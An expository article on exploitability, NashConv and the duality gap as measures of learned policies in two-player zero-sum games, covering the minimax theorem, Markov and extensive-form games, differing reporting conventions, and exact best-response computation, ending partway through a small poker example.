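# Exploitability and duality gap: measuring learned policies in two-player zero-sum games

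## Zero-sum games, policies and best responses

Exploitability and the duality gap measure how badly policies for a two-player zero-sum game do against opponents who play the best possible reply. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, whatever one player wins the other loses. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can tell apart. Programs now learn policies by playing very large numbers of games, often against copies of themselves.

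A policy is harder to evaluate when it faces an opponent. A program that steers a lone robot through a maze can be graded by its average reward, but in a game that average depends on the opponent, who is not known in advance. A policy may beat every opponent it trained against and still have a weakness that a new one quickly finds. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, takes the usual approach of planning for the worst case and illustrates it with chess. One move wins a pawn whatever the reply. Another wins a rook against nearly every reply but loses the queen to a single one. A player who knows that the opponent will miss that reply should go for the rook, but one who knows nothing about the opponent has good reason to take the pawn.

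### Matrix games and the minimax theorem

The simplest setting for this reasoning is the matrix game. The first player picks a row, the second picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The entry $M(a,b)$ where row $a$ meets column $b$ is the first player's payoff, and the second player receives its negative. For rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the matrix is:

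| First player's choice | Second plays rock | Second plays paper | Second plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A mixed strategy is a policy that randomises over the rows (written $x$) or over the columns (written $y$). When both players randomise independently, the first player's expected payoff is

$$V^{x,y} = \sum_{a,b} x(a)\,M(a,b)\,y(b).$$

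The first player wants this number large and the second wants it small.

A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against one fixed opposing policy. Suppose the first player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this mixture, rock earns the second player 0 on average, paper earns 1/4 and scissors loses 1/4, so the best response is to play paper every time. Some single action is always a best response, because the payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions and can't exceed the largest of them.

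Suppose the first player must announce a policy before the second one chooses. The second will play a best response, so the first should announce the $x$ that maximizes $\min_y V^{x,y}$. If the second player must announce first instead, they should choose the $y$ that minimizes $\max_x V^{x,y}$. Announcing first is never an advantage, so the max-min is at most the min-max. The gap is large in rock-paper-scissors when players are restricted to single actions. Whoever announces first loses 1, so the max-min is −1 and the min-max is +1.

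Mixed strategies close this difference completely. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that for every finite matrix game

$$\max_x \min_y V^{x,y} \;=\; \min_y \max_x V^{x,y} \;=\; V^*.$$

This is the minimax theorem, and $V^*$ is the value of the game. The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem. According to *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*, he also communicated von Neumann's first announcement of the result to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and each player secures it by choosing each action with probability 1/3.

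A first player who uses a maximising $x^*$ earns at least $V^*$ on average against any opponent, even one who knows $x^*$. A second player who uses a minimising $y^*$ holds any opponent to at most $V^*$ on average. Schmid points out that when players alternate seats, as in poker or chess, a player with an optimal policy for each seat cannot lose on average, because the value of one seat is the negative of the value of the other.

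An optimal policy guarantees a minimum expected payoff, but it may never earn more than that. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform mixture earns 0 on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper earns 1 every round.

### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a policy pair in which each policy is a best response to the other. For a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ this means that

$$V^{x,y^*} \;\le\; V^{x^*,y^*} \;\le\; V^{x^*,y} \qquad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

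The definition applies to games with any number of players and any payoffs. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium in mixed strategies.

In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium pairs are exactly the pairs of worst-case-optimal policies. Take an equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$. Because $y^*$ is a best response to $x^*$, $V^{x^*,y^*}$ is the least that $x^*$ can earn against any opponent. If some other policy guaranteed more than that, it would earn more against $y^*$, and $x^*$ would not be a best response to $y^*$. The same argument works for $y^*$. The converse uses the minimax theorem. If $x^*$ guarantees at least $V^*$ and $y^*$ concedes at most $V^*$, the payoff when they meet is exactly $V^*$ and neither player can improve on it alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, noted that in the two-person zero-sum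 case the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem.

The term "equilibrium policy" can refer to one player's policy in an equilibrium, and that policy's guarantee holds whatever the opponent plays.

### Why any equilibrium will do, and where that stops

If a two-player zero-sum game has more than one equilibrium, it has infinitely many, because a suitable mixture of two equilibrium policies is also an equilibrium policy. Two players trained separately might learn halves of different equilibria, which looks like a problem.

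It turns out to be harmless. Let $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ both be equilibria. Then

$$V^{x_1,y_1} \ge V^{x_2,y_1} \ge V^{x_2,y_2} \ge V^{x_1,y_2} \ge V^{x_1,y_1}.$$

The first and last steps hold because neither player gains by leaving the first equilibrium, and the middle two because neither gains by leaving the second. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. It quickly follows that the crossed pairs $(x_1,y_2)$ and $(x_2,y_1)$ are also equilibria, a property Nash called interchangeability. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) shows this in a somewhat more general setting.

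*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) applies interchangeability to games in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker picks one to hit. The payoffs need not sum to zero, but the equilibria correspond to those of a related zero-sum game, so they are still interchangeable. If the attacker cannot observe the guard plan, the defender therefore does not need to guess which equilibrium the attacker will play.

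Learning algorithms may well reach different equilibria of the same game. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) studies this on games with known sets of equilibria, including versions of matching pennies with extra "safe" actions that leave the value unchanged. All equilibrium policies for a player have the same worst-case payoff, but some may gain more than others from the same mistake by a weak opponent.

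Interchangeability can fail with general payoffs, as an example from Nash's paper shows. Each player has two actions. Both earn 1 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Matching on either action is an equilibrium, but if each player follows a different one of these equilibria, both lose 10. In a third equilibrium, both players toss a coin and lose 4.5 on average. The game therefore has no single value, and an equilibrium policy can earn far less than its equilibrium payoff if the partner follows a different equilibrium.

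Keeping the sum at zero does not help once a third player joins. Schmid explains that any two-player game with general payoffs can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game with the same difficulty by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and absorbs the surplus. In Nash's example, the dummy would lose 2 when the others match and collect 20 when they do not. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) concludes that a Nash equilibrium cannot serve directly as a prescription for play outside two-player zero-sum games. Some games with more players have a single equilibrium, including a three-player poker game that Nash solved, but even that equilibrium only rules out gains by one player deviating alone. Two players who change their policies together may still profit at the third's expense.

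### Markov games

Most games of interest last more than one move. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit Lloyd Shapley with introducing, in 1953, the first general model of a game that changes as the players act. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought this model to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. The model is now called a Markov game.

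*Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the episodic version, in which each episode lasts $H$ steps. At step $h$, both players see the current state $s$ and act at the same time, the first choosing $a$ and the second $b$. The first player receives a reward $r_h(s,a,b)$ between −1 and 1, and the second loses the same amount. The next state follows a distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s,a,b)$ that depends on both actions. Turn-based games are a special case in which only one player's action has any effect in each state.

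A policy $\pi$ for the first player gives a distribution over actions for every step and state, and so does a policy $\nu$ for the second. $V_h^{\pi,\nu}(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ onwards, starting in state $s$. A star marks a best response:

$$V_h^{\pi,*}(s) = \min_{\nu} V_h^{\pi,\nu}(s), \qquad V_h^{*,\nu}(s) = \max_{\pi} V_h^{\pi,\nu}(s).$$

When written without a step or state, $V^{\pi,\nu}$ means the payoff of a whole episode from its initial state. Finding a best response is an ordinary one-player problem, because an opponent with a fixed policy is part of the environment.

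Equilibrium values take more work, because neither side is fixed. They satisfy a Bellman equation, that is, a recursion that computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. With $V_{H+1}^* = 0$ after the last step,

$$Q_h^*(s,a,b) = r_h(s,a,b) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s,a,b)}\, V_{h+1}^*(s'),$$

$$V_h^*(s) = \max_x \min_y \sum_{a,b} x(a)\,y(b)\,Q_h^*(s,a,b).$$

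For a fixed state $s$ and step $h$, the numbers $Q_h^*(s,a,b)$ form a payoff matrix. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, and solving the matrix game gives the value of $s$ at step $h$. The minimax theorem applies in every state, so the order of max and min doesn't change this value. Anyone who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can compute the values by working backwards from step $H$, solving one matrix game for each state at each step.

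In a two-step game with no reward at the first step, both players begin by choosing left or right. If both go left, they reach a state worth 1 to the first player. If both go right, they reach one worth 1/2, and if they differ, they reach one worth 0. If the first player goes left with probability $p$, the payoff is $p$ against left and $(1-p)/2$ against right. The smaller of the two is largest at $p = 1/3$, where both equal 1/3. The first player therefore goes left only one time in three, even though the larger reward is there. If the first player went left more often, the second player could go right and hold the payoff below 1/3.

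### Games with hidden information

In a Markov game, both players see the state, and the only thing hidden from each is the other's simultaneous choice. Poker needs a different model, the extensive-form game. This is a tree in which each node is a position with the full history that led to it, each branch is an action or a chance event such as a deal, and each leaf has a payoff. Hidden information is represented by information sets, which are groups of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. A policy must prescribe the same action probabilities at every position in an information set, because the player does not know which of them is the real one.

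MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) uses the example of Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck and deals each player one card. A first player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two deals are different nodes of the tree but belong to one information set. Rock-paper-scissors also fits the model. One player moves first in the tree, and the three resulting positions form a single information set for the other player.

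The theory of matrix games carries over if players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they saw or did. Any such game converts into a matrix game with one row for each complete plan, which names one action for every information set. The minimax theorem, the value and interchangeability all follow. In Kuhn poker the first player has six information sets with two actions each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 plans. The number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the tree, so nobody solves large games by writing out the matrix. Kuhn's theorem, which Sakos (2025) covers in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, shows that a player with perfect recall can achieve the same results by randomising separately at each information set as by randomising over complete plans. The notation $V^{\pi,\nu}$, $V^{\pi,*}$ and $V^{*,\nu}$ keeps its meaning, with $\pi$ and $\nu$ now giving action probabilities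 at information sets instead of states.

The Bellman equation is harder to apply when information is hidden. In chess, the value of a position depends only on how the players continue from there. In the tree for rock-paper-scissors, the second player's best action depends on how often the first player chose each move, which was decided further up the tree. A best response in a game with hidden information must therefore account for how likely the opponent's policy was to lead to each position in an information set, as well as what the opponent will do next.

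## What exploitability and the duality gap measure

A first player with policy $\pi$ earns $V^{\pi,*}$ against an opponent who plays a best response. An optimal policy would earn $V^*$ in the same position. The exploitability of $\pi$ is the shortfall, and the exploitability of a second player's policy $\nu$ is the amount it concedes beyond $V^*$:

$$\mathrm{expl}_1(\pi) = V^* - V^{\pi,*}, \qquad \mathrm{expl}_2(\nu) = V^{*,\nu} - V^*.$$

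Adding the two gives the duality gap of the pair:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi,\nu) = V^{*,\nu} - V^{\pi,*}.$$

The game's value cancels out of the sum, so two best responses are enough to compute the gap, even in an unsolved game.

### The sandwich inequality

The gap is never negative, because the value always lies between the two best-response payoffs:

$$V^{\pi,*} \;\le\; V^* \;\le\; V^{*,\nu}.$$

By definition $V^*$ is the largest $V^{\pi,*}$ that any policy achieves, so no particular $\pi$ can exceed it. By the minimax theorem $V^*$ is also the smallest possible $V^{*,\nu}$, so no particular $\nu$ can get below it. The pair's own payoff lies in the same interval,

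$$V^{\pi,*} \;\le\; V^{\pi,\nu} \;\le\; V^{*,\nu},$$

since a best-responding opponent does at least as much damage to $\pi$ as $\nu$ does, and a best response to $\nu$ earns at least as much as $\pi$. Xie and colleagues call these inequalities weak duality and state them for every step and state of a Markov game.

The gap is therefore zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If the gap is zero, the interval shrinks to a point, so $V^{\pi,*} = V^{\pi,\nu} = V^{*,\nu}$. The first equality means that $\nu$ is a best response to $\pi$, and the second means that $\pi$ is a best response to $\nu$. Conversely, if two policies are best responses to each other, all three values are equal and the gap is zero.

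Even when the gap is positive, the two best-response values bound the value of the game, $V^*$. If they are −0.03 and 0.05, then $V^*$ lies between those two numbers.

### The same term in optimisation

In optimisation, "duality gap" often refers instead to the difference between the optimal values of a problem and its dual. For a matrix game, finding the $x$ with the best worst-case payoff is a linear programme, and finding the $y$ that minimises the opponent's best payoff is its dual. The minimax theorem makes the difference between their optimal values zero in every finite matrix game.

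The gap of a policy pair is the difference between the objectives of the two programmes at the players' current policies, which are usually not optimal. $V^{x,*}$ is the objective of one programme at $x$, and $V^{*,y}$ is the objective of the other at $y$. In rock-paper-scissors, both programmes have an optimal value of 0, but if both players always choose rock, the gap is 2, because either player could switch to paper and win 1 instead of drawing.

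The two meanings of "duality gap" are connected when the policies are restricted. If each player in rock-paper-scissors must choose a single action rather than mixing actions, the max-min and min-max values differ by 2, so even the best available pair of policies has a gap of 2.

### Approximate equilibria and the factor of two

Suppose the gap of $(\pi,\nu)$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The first player could gain $V^{*,\nu} - V^{\pi,\nu}$ by switching to a best response, and the second could gain $V^{\pi,\nu} - V^{\pi,*}$. Both gains are nonnegative and sum to the gap, so neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$.

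Conversely, if neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies, the gap is at most $2\varepsilon$. This bound is tight in rock-paper-scissors when both players always play rock, because each can gain 1 by switching to paper and the gap is 2. The gap can also equal the larger of the two gains. If the first player always plays rock and the second mixes uniformly, the second can gain 1 by switching to paper, the first can gain nothing, and the gap is 1.

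Papers define approximate equilibrium in two ways. Xie and colleagues require the gap to be at most $\varepsilon$. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which introduced a widely used library of games and learning algorithms, requires only that each player's gain from deviating alone be at most $\varepsilon$. Under the first definition, the policy $\pi$ earns at least $V^* - \varepsilon$ against any opponent. The second guarantees only $V^* - 2\varepsilon$, because $\pi$ may earn $\varepsilon$ less than the value against its current opponent and lose another $\varepsilon$ when that opponent improves.

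### Two definitions of one player's exploitability

So far the yardstick for a single policy has been the value of the game. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define exploitability this way. Xie and colleagues instead start from what the pair currently earns, and take each player's exploitability to be the loss that player would suffer if the opponent alone switched to a best response:

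$$V^{\pi,\nu} - V^{\pi,*} \quad\text{for the first player}, \qquad V^{*,\nu} - V^{\pi,\nu} \quad\text{for the second}.$$

A pair of lopsided rock-paper-scissors policies shows how far the definitions differ. In the order rock, paper, scissors, let $x = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$ and $y = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4)$. Against $y$, rock earns the first player −1/4 on average, paper 0 and scissors 1/4, so $V^{*,y} = 1/4$. Weighting those three payoffs by $x$ gives the payoff of the pair:

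$$V^{x,y} = \tfrac12\cdot\left(-\tfrac14\right) + \tfrac14\cdot 0 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 = -\tfrac1{16}.$$

The second player's best response to $x$ is paper, which leaves the first player with $V^{x,*} = -1/4$. The gap is $1/4 - (-1/4) = 1/2$, and the two definitions divide it differently.

| Yardstick | First player | Second player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the game, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
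| Payoff of the pair, −1/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 | 1/2 |

The policies are equally bad when measured against the value, which seems right because each overplays one action by the same amount. Using the current payoff as the baseline makes the first player look safer, but only because $x$ is already losing 1/16 to $y$, so its payoff has less room to fall.

That makes pair-based exploitability a poor measure of a single policy. If the second player switches to playing paper every time, the policy $x$ still loses 1/4 to a best response, but it now faces that best response, so its pair-based exploitability falls to zero. Its value-based exploitability stays at 1/4. Both definitions give the same sum for the pair, and Xie and colleagues mostly work with sums, including the total duality gap, which sums the gaps over all episodes in a training run.

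The labels can also be misleading, because 5/16 is both the loss to which the second player is exposed and the gain available to the first. A table of gains from switching will list it under the first player's name.

### Why alternating seats removes the value

The value-based definition requires knowing $V^*$. Johanson and colleagues note that in large games such as poker, this value is unknown and would take too much computation to find. They instead evaluate an agent that has a policy for each seat and alternates between the seats.

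Call the agent's policies $\pi$ and $\nu$. When the agent sits first, a best-responding opponent wins $-V^{\pi,*}$. When it sits second, the opponent wins $V^{*,\nu}$. Over equal numbers of games in each seat, the opponent's average winnings are

$$\frac{V^{*,\nu} - V^{\pi,*}}{2},$$

which is half the duality gap. The advantage of one seat cancels the disadvantage of the other, so nobody needs to know $V^*$. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, read exploitability in just this way, as the expected return of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time.

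The seat advantage can be large. Rudolph and colleagues computed the values of five games with hidden information, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. A version of liar's dice is nearly fair, with a value of about 0.018 to the first player. Phantom tic-tac-toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, has a value of about 0.67. In 3×3 Dark Hex, a connection game with hidden moves, the value is 1, so the first player can force a win. A second player who loses every game of Dark Hex to a perfect opponent therefore has an exploitability of zero.

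The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests learned policies on six video games that are symmetric between the players. Symmetry makes each game's value zero, so a policy's exploitability is its loss to a best response, with no adjustment for the game's value.

### Conventions that change the published number

*OpenSpiel* defines NashConv as the sum of all players' gains from switching to a best response, and exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs cancel in that sum, as *RSD-Poker* (2026) notes, so NashConv is the sum of the two best-response values, which equals the duality gap. Exploitability is then half the gap.

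Many authors use "exploitability" for the whole sum. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, train policies for games with continuous actions by minimising an approximation to undivided NashConv, which they call "exploitability". *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) also adds the two players' terms without halving them. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization*, instead average over players. They hide a recognisable signature in an agent's play and bound how much this raises exploitability. They note that a pair with exploitability $\varepsilon$ is only a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. For example, when rock plays a uniform opponent, half the gap is 1/2, but one player can gain 1.

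Other papers use only one player's term. *Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (2025) reports how much an opponent's best-response payoff against a strategy exceeds the payoff when that strategy plays itself. In a symmetric game the self-play payoff is zero, so the result agrees with the value-based definition.

*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) and *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) define exploitability as the largest gain available to any one player. Ganzfried presents this as an extension of the usual two-player definition, which sets a pair's exploitability to that of its worse policy. Both measures are zero for the same pairs, but they can differ for others. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the worse policy has a value-based exploitability of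 1/4, while the largest gain is 5/16.

The table applies each convention to that example.

| Convention | Formula | Result | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| NashConv, the full duality gap | $V^{*,\nu} - V^{\pi,*}$ | 1/2 | Martin and Sandholm; *Virtual Double Oracle* |
| NashConv/2, the average over seats | $(V^{*,\nu} - V^{\pi,*})/2$ | 1/4 | *OpenSpiel*; Johanson and colleagues; Kim and Sandholm; Rudolph and colleagues |
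| One seat, against the value | $V^* - V^{\pi,*}$ | 1/4 | Johanson and colleagues; *Reinforcement Learning* |
| One seat, against the current payoff | $V^{\pi,\nu} - V^{\pi,*}$ | 3/16 | Xie and colleagues |
| Largest single gain | larger of $V^{*,\nu} - V^{\pi,\nu}$ and $V^{\pi,\nu} - V^{\pi,*}$ | 5/16 | Ganzfried; *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* |

The average over seats matches the one-seat figure here only because the two policies are equally exploitable. In general, exploitability differs between seats, and a one-seat figure can be anything from zero to the full gap.

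A factor of two is large enough to reverse a comparison between algorithms. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) report that one of their search programs has an exploitability of 0.9074 on Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. They average over seats, so the same program has a NashConv of about 1.81. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) describes an attempt to reproduce published results. Some of those results were reported in exploitability and others in NashConv, so the report uses exploitability throughout. *OpenSpiel* plots some of its learning curves in exploitability and others in NashConv.

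When a game's payoffs sum to a nonzero constant, the two best-response values also sum to that constant at an equilibrium, so *OpenSpiel* subtracts it before halving. For example, if a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, the constant is 1, and without the subtraction an equilibrium pair of policies would appear to have an exploitability of 1/2.

The best responses must also be chosen from all policies in the full game. *Virtual Double Oracle* concerns algorithms that build up a pool of policies and look for an equilibrium within it. It splits full-game exploitability into the gains from replies inside the pool and the extra gains from replies outside it. A pair of policies can have zero exploitability within the pool and still be badly exploitable in the full game. Similarly, when an algorithm adds a regularisation term to the payoffs, the duality gap in the altered game may differ from the gap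 in the original.

### Starting states and units

In a Markov game the gap also depends on where play begins. Xie and colleagues measure it from the initial state of an episode. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, takes the worst state instead:

$$\max_s \left[ V^{*,\nu}(s) - V^{\pi,*}(s) \right].$$

This is a stricter test, because a pair of policies can be optimal from the start of the game and still play badly in states it never reaches. Suppose the first player can either stop immediately for a payoff of 0 or give up 2 to play one round of rock-paper-scissors. Even winning the round leaves the first player at −1, so stopping is optimal. If the first player stops, but both players would choose rock if the round were played, the gap is 0 from the start of the game and 2 from the start of the round.

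Two bounds with the same formula can therefore guarantee different things. Zhang compares several learning results, including two from other groups whose bounds on the gap shrink at the same rate as data accumulates. One holds from every starting state with high probability, while the other bounds only the expected gap under a fixed distribution of starting states.

The size of the gap also depends on the length of the game. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $H$ steps per episode, the gap can reach $2H$, so a gap of 0.5 is 25% of the maximum when $H = 1$ but only 0.025% when $H = 1{,}000$. In Zhang's version, the game never ends, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ at each step, so the gap can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* avoids the problem by expressing its figures as fractions of the payoff range.

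Poker researchers usually measure exploitability in blinds, the forced bets that open a hand. The common unit is a thousandth of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g, mb/g or mb/h. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) uses whole big blinds and reports NashConv/2. The exploitability of its test opponents for Leduc poker ranges from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand, or 150 to 1,260 mbb/g. Comparing these figures with ones in chips requires knowing how many chips make up a big blind.

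### A distance in payoff

Authors often describe exploitability as a distance from equilibrium. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) does so, and Kim and Sandholm speak of a "strategic distance". This distance is in payoff, so a policy with low exploitability need not choose its actions with nearly the same probabilities as an equilibrium policy.

Consider this game, with the first player's payoffs in the cells.

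| First player's choice | Second plays left | Second plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | −0.01 | 2 |

The second player always prefers left because it concedes less in both rows. Against left, the first player prefers top. Top and left therefore form the only equilibrium, and the value is 0. Always choosing bottom is as far from the first player's equilibrium policy as a policy can be, since the two never choose the same action. Yet the exploitability of bottom is only 0.01, and the pair of bottom and left has a duality gap of 0.01. Bottom also earns more than top if the second player mistakenly chooses right.

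Dark Hex, a benchmark game, is a more extreme case. The game's value for the second player is a certain loss, so every second-player policy has an exploitability of zero. Exploitability therefore cannot distinguish a second player who moves at random from one whom most opponents would find harder to beat.

In a matrix game, a policy close to an equilibrium policy is hard to exploit. If two policies differ by a total of $d$ in their action probabilities, their payoffs against any opponent differ by at most $d$ times the largest absolute payoff. Zhang uses this kind of argument to convert an earlier result about the squared distance between policies into a bound on the duality gap.

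This one-way relation is helpful in large games. Rudolph and colleagues argue that to succeed in them, a policy must be strong in a vast number of situations it never encountered in training, but "not necessarily numerically close to Nash". However, exploitability doesn't show what is wrong with a policy. In the *StratFormer* experiments, two opponents have the same exploitability of 0.53 big blinds per hand, although one calls too much and never folds, while the other plays few hands and rarely raises.

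### Why the policies must be independent

All of these definitions assume that the two players randomise independently. Suppose a referee in rock-paper-scissors instead picks the second player's action uniformly and always gives the first player the action that beats it. Each player, viewed alone, chooses uniformly, so $V^{\pi,*} = V^{*,\nu} = 0$ and the gap is zero. Yet the first player earns 1 every round. That payoff lies outside the interval from $V^{\pi,*}$ to $V^{*,\nu}$, so the second half of the sandwich inequality fails. The first player wins only because the referee correlates the actions, and would earn 0 on average against an opponent who randomises independently.

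Some learning algorithms use correlated play internally. At each state, Xie and colleagues' algorithm computes a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over both players' actions that neither player can improve on by committing in advance to some other action. A coarse correlated equilibrium takes less computation to find than a Nash equilibrium when the players have different payoff matrices. The matrices differ in this algorithm because one player uses optimistic estimates and the other uses pessimistic ones. Before measuring the gap, Xie and colleagues split the joint distribution into its marginals, which give each player an independent policy.

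When both players share a single zero-sum matrix, the marginals $\pi$ and $\nu$ of the joint distribution are an exact Nash equilibrium. Let $v$ be the first player's expected payoff under the joint distribution. The first player can't gain by committing to another action, so $V^{*,\nu} \le v$. The second can't either, so $v \le V^{\pi,*}$. The sandwich inequality gives $V^{\pi,*} \le V^{*,\nu}$, so all three values are equal and the duality gap is zero. This argument doesn't apply when the players have different matrices, so the gap of the split policies then needs a separate bound.

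### What NashConv loses in other games

NashConv is defined for any number of players and any payoffs, and it is still zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Outside two-player zero-sum games, however, a NashConv of zero no longer guarantees anything about each policy on its own. In Nash's matching game, a pair of policies that match has a NashConv of zero, but either policy loses 10 against a partner who always plays the other action. With three or more players, NashConv also leaves out any gain that requires two players to switch together.

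Minimising the measure is also harder with general payoffs or more than two players. In a two-player zero-sum matrix game, $V^{*,y}$ is the largest of several functions that are linear in $y$, and $V^{x,*}$ is the smallest of several that are linear in $x$. Their difference is a convex function of the pair $(x, y)$, so any local minimum is a global one. The measure reduces to this difference because the players' current payoffs, which involve products of probabilities from both policies, cancel. In the other games those products remain, and a search that moves downhill can get stuck. Ganzfried notes that an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game can be computed in polynomial time, whereas computing one in the other cases is PPAD-hard, a standard sign of intractability.

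The choice between a sum and a maximum also affects how well an algorithm can minimise the players' gains. Ganzfried ran a descent method on three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, a game that no exact algorithm known to him can solve. Minimising the largest gain directly left it at 0.0236, while minimising the sum of the gains reduced the largest gain to 0.0016, apparently because the sum is smoother and its slope gives a better direction for the next step. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for two-player poker, improved quickly on the same game for several hundred iterations and then got markedly worse. It is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with three players.

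## Computing a best response exactly

Once one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces a one-player problem in which the opponent's moves are random events with known probabilities. Computing the duality gap of a policy pair requires solving two such problems, one for each player.

### Backward induction in a Markov game

Suppose the second player's policy $\nu$ is fixed and the first player wants a best response. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so $V_{H+1}^{*,\nu} = 0$. At every earlier step the first player averages over the opponent's actions and picks the best of their own:

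$$V_h^{*,\nu}(s) = \max_a \sum_b \nu_h(b \mid s)\Big[ r_h(s,a,b) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s,a,b)} V_{h+1}^{*,\nu}(s') \Big].$$

This resembles the Bellman equation for equilibrium values, but each state requires only taking the largest of $A$ numbers instead of solving a matrix game. The computation takes at most about $H S^2 A B$ multiplications. $V^{\pi,*}$ is computed the same way, with the players' roles swapped and a min in place of the max.

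In the two-step game described earlier, the first player scores 1 if both players choose left, 1/2 if both choose right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each player's policy is to choose left or right with equal probability. The first player's best response to the second player's policy is left, which scores 1/2 on average. The second player's best response to the first player's policy is right, which limits the first player's average score to 1/4. The duality gap is therefore 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and the value of the game, 1/3, lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

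The recursion assumes that $\nu$ depends only on the step and the current state. If the opponent also reacts to earlier events, the state must include whatever they remember, which can make the problem much larger.

### Walking the tree when information is hidden

*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with hidden information and a fixed opponent as a partially observable decision problem, in which a single player acts on incomplete observations. The responder can use the opponent's policy and the odds of every deal to calculate how likely each possible position is.

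The standard algorithm, which Johanson and colleagues describe before improving on it, starts with the reach probability $\rho(h)$ of each position $h$. This is the product of the probabilities of all chance events and fixed player's actions on the path to $h$. It leaves out the responder's own actions because, with perfect recall, they are the same on the path to every position in a given responder information set, so they can't affect which action is best there.

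The algorithm passes these probabilities down the tree and values back up. Let $W(h)$ be the responder's value at $h$, weighted by reach probability.

- At the end of the game, $W(z) = \rho(z)\,u(z)$, where $u(z)$ is the responder's payoff.
- Where chance or the fixed player moves, $W(h)$ is the sum of $W$ over the positions that can follow. The weights already contain the probabilities, so a plain sum is enough.
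- Where the responder moves, the algorithm adds up the values of each action over the whole information set $I$ and chooses once: $a_I = \arg\max_a \sum_{h \in I} W(ha)$, where $ha$ is the position after action $a$.

The value at the root is the best response's payoff. Dividing by an information set's total probability is unnecessary because it would scale the values of all its actions equally.

Under the third rule, a program can't choose an action when it reaches the first position of an information set. It also needs the values from every other position in the set, which may lie in distant branches of the tree. Johanson and colleagues therefore describe a walk over the responder's own view of the game, in which each node stands for a group of positions that the responder cannot tell apart.

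### A one-card bluffing game

A small poker game shows the calculation in full. Each player antes 1. Player 1 is equally likely to get a High or a Low card, and player 2 holds a card ranked between the two. Player 1 can check, in which case the better card wins the antes, or bet 1 more. After a bet, player 2 can fold and lose the ante or call by adding 1. If player 2 calls, the better card wins. Roger Myerson introduced a game of this kind in a 1991 textbook. *Sample games*, a list of examples that come with the game-theory package Gambit, includes a version in which a strong hand wins even without betting, as here. Gambit's tutorial *Stripped-down poker* builds a similar game and computes an equilibrium for it.

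Suppose player 1 always bets High and bluffs with Low with probability $b$. After a bet, player 2 has one information set with two positions in it. Player 1 holds High with reach probability 1/2, or Low with reach probability $b/2$. Player 2's two actions have these values:

$$\text{call: } \tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac{b}{2}(2) = b - 1, \qquad \text{fold: } \tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac{b}{2}(-1) = -\tfrac{1+b}{2}.$$

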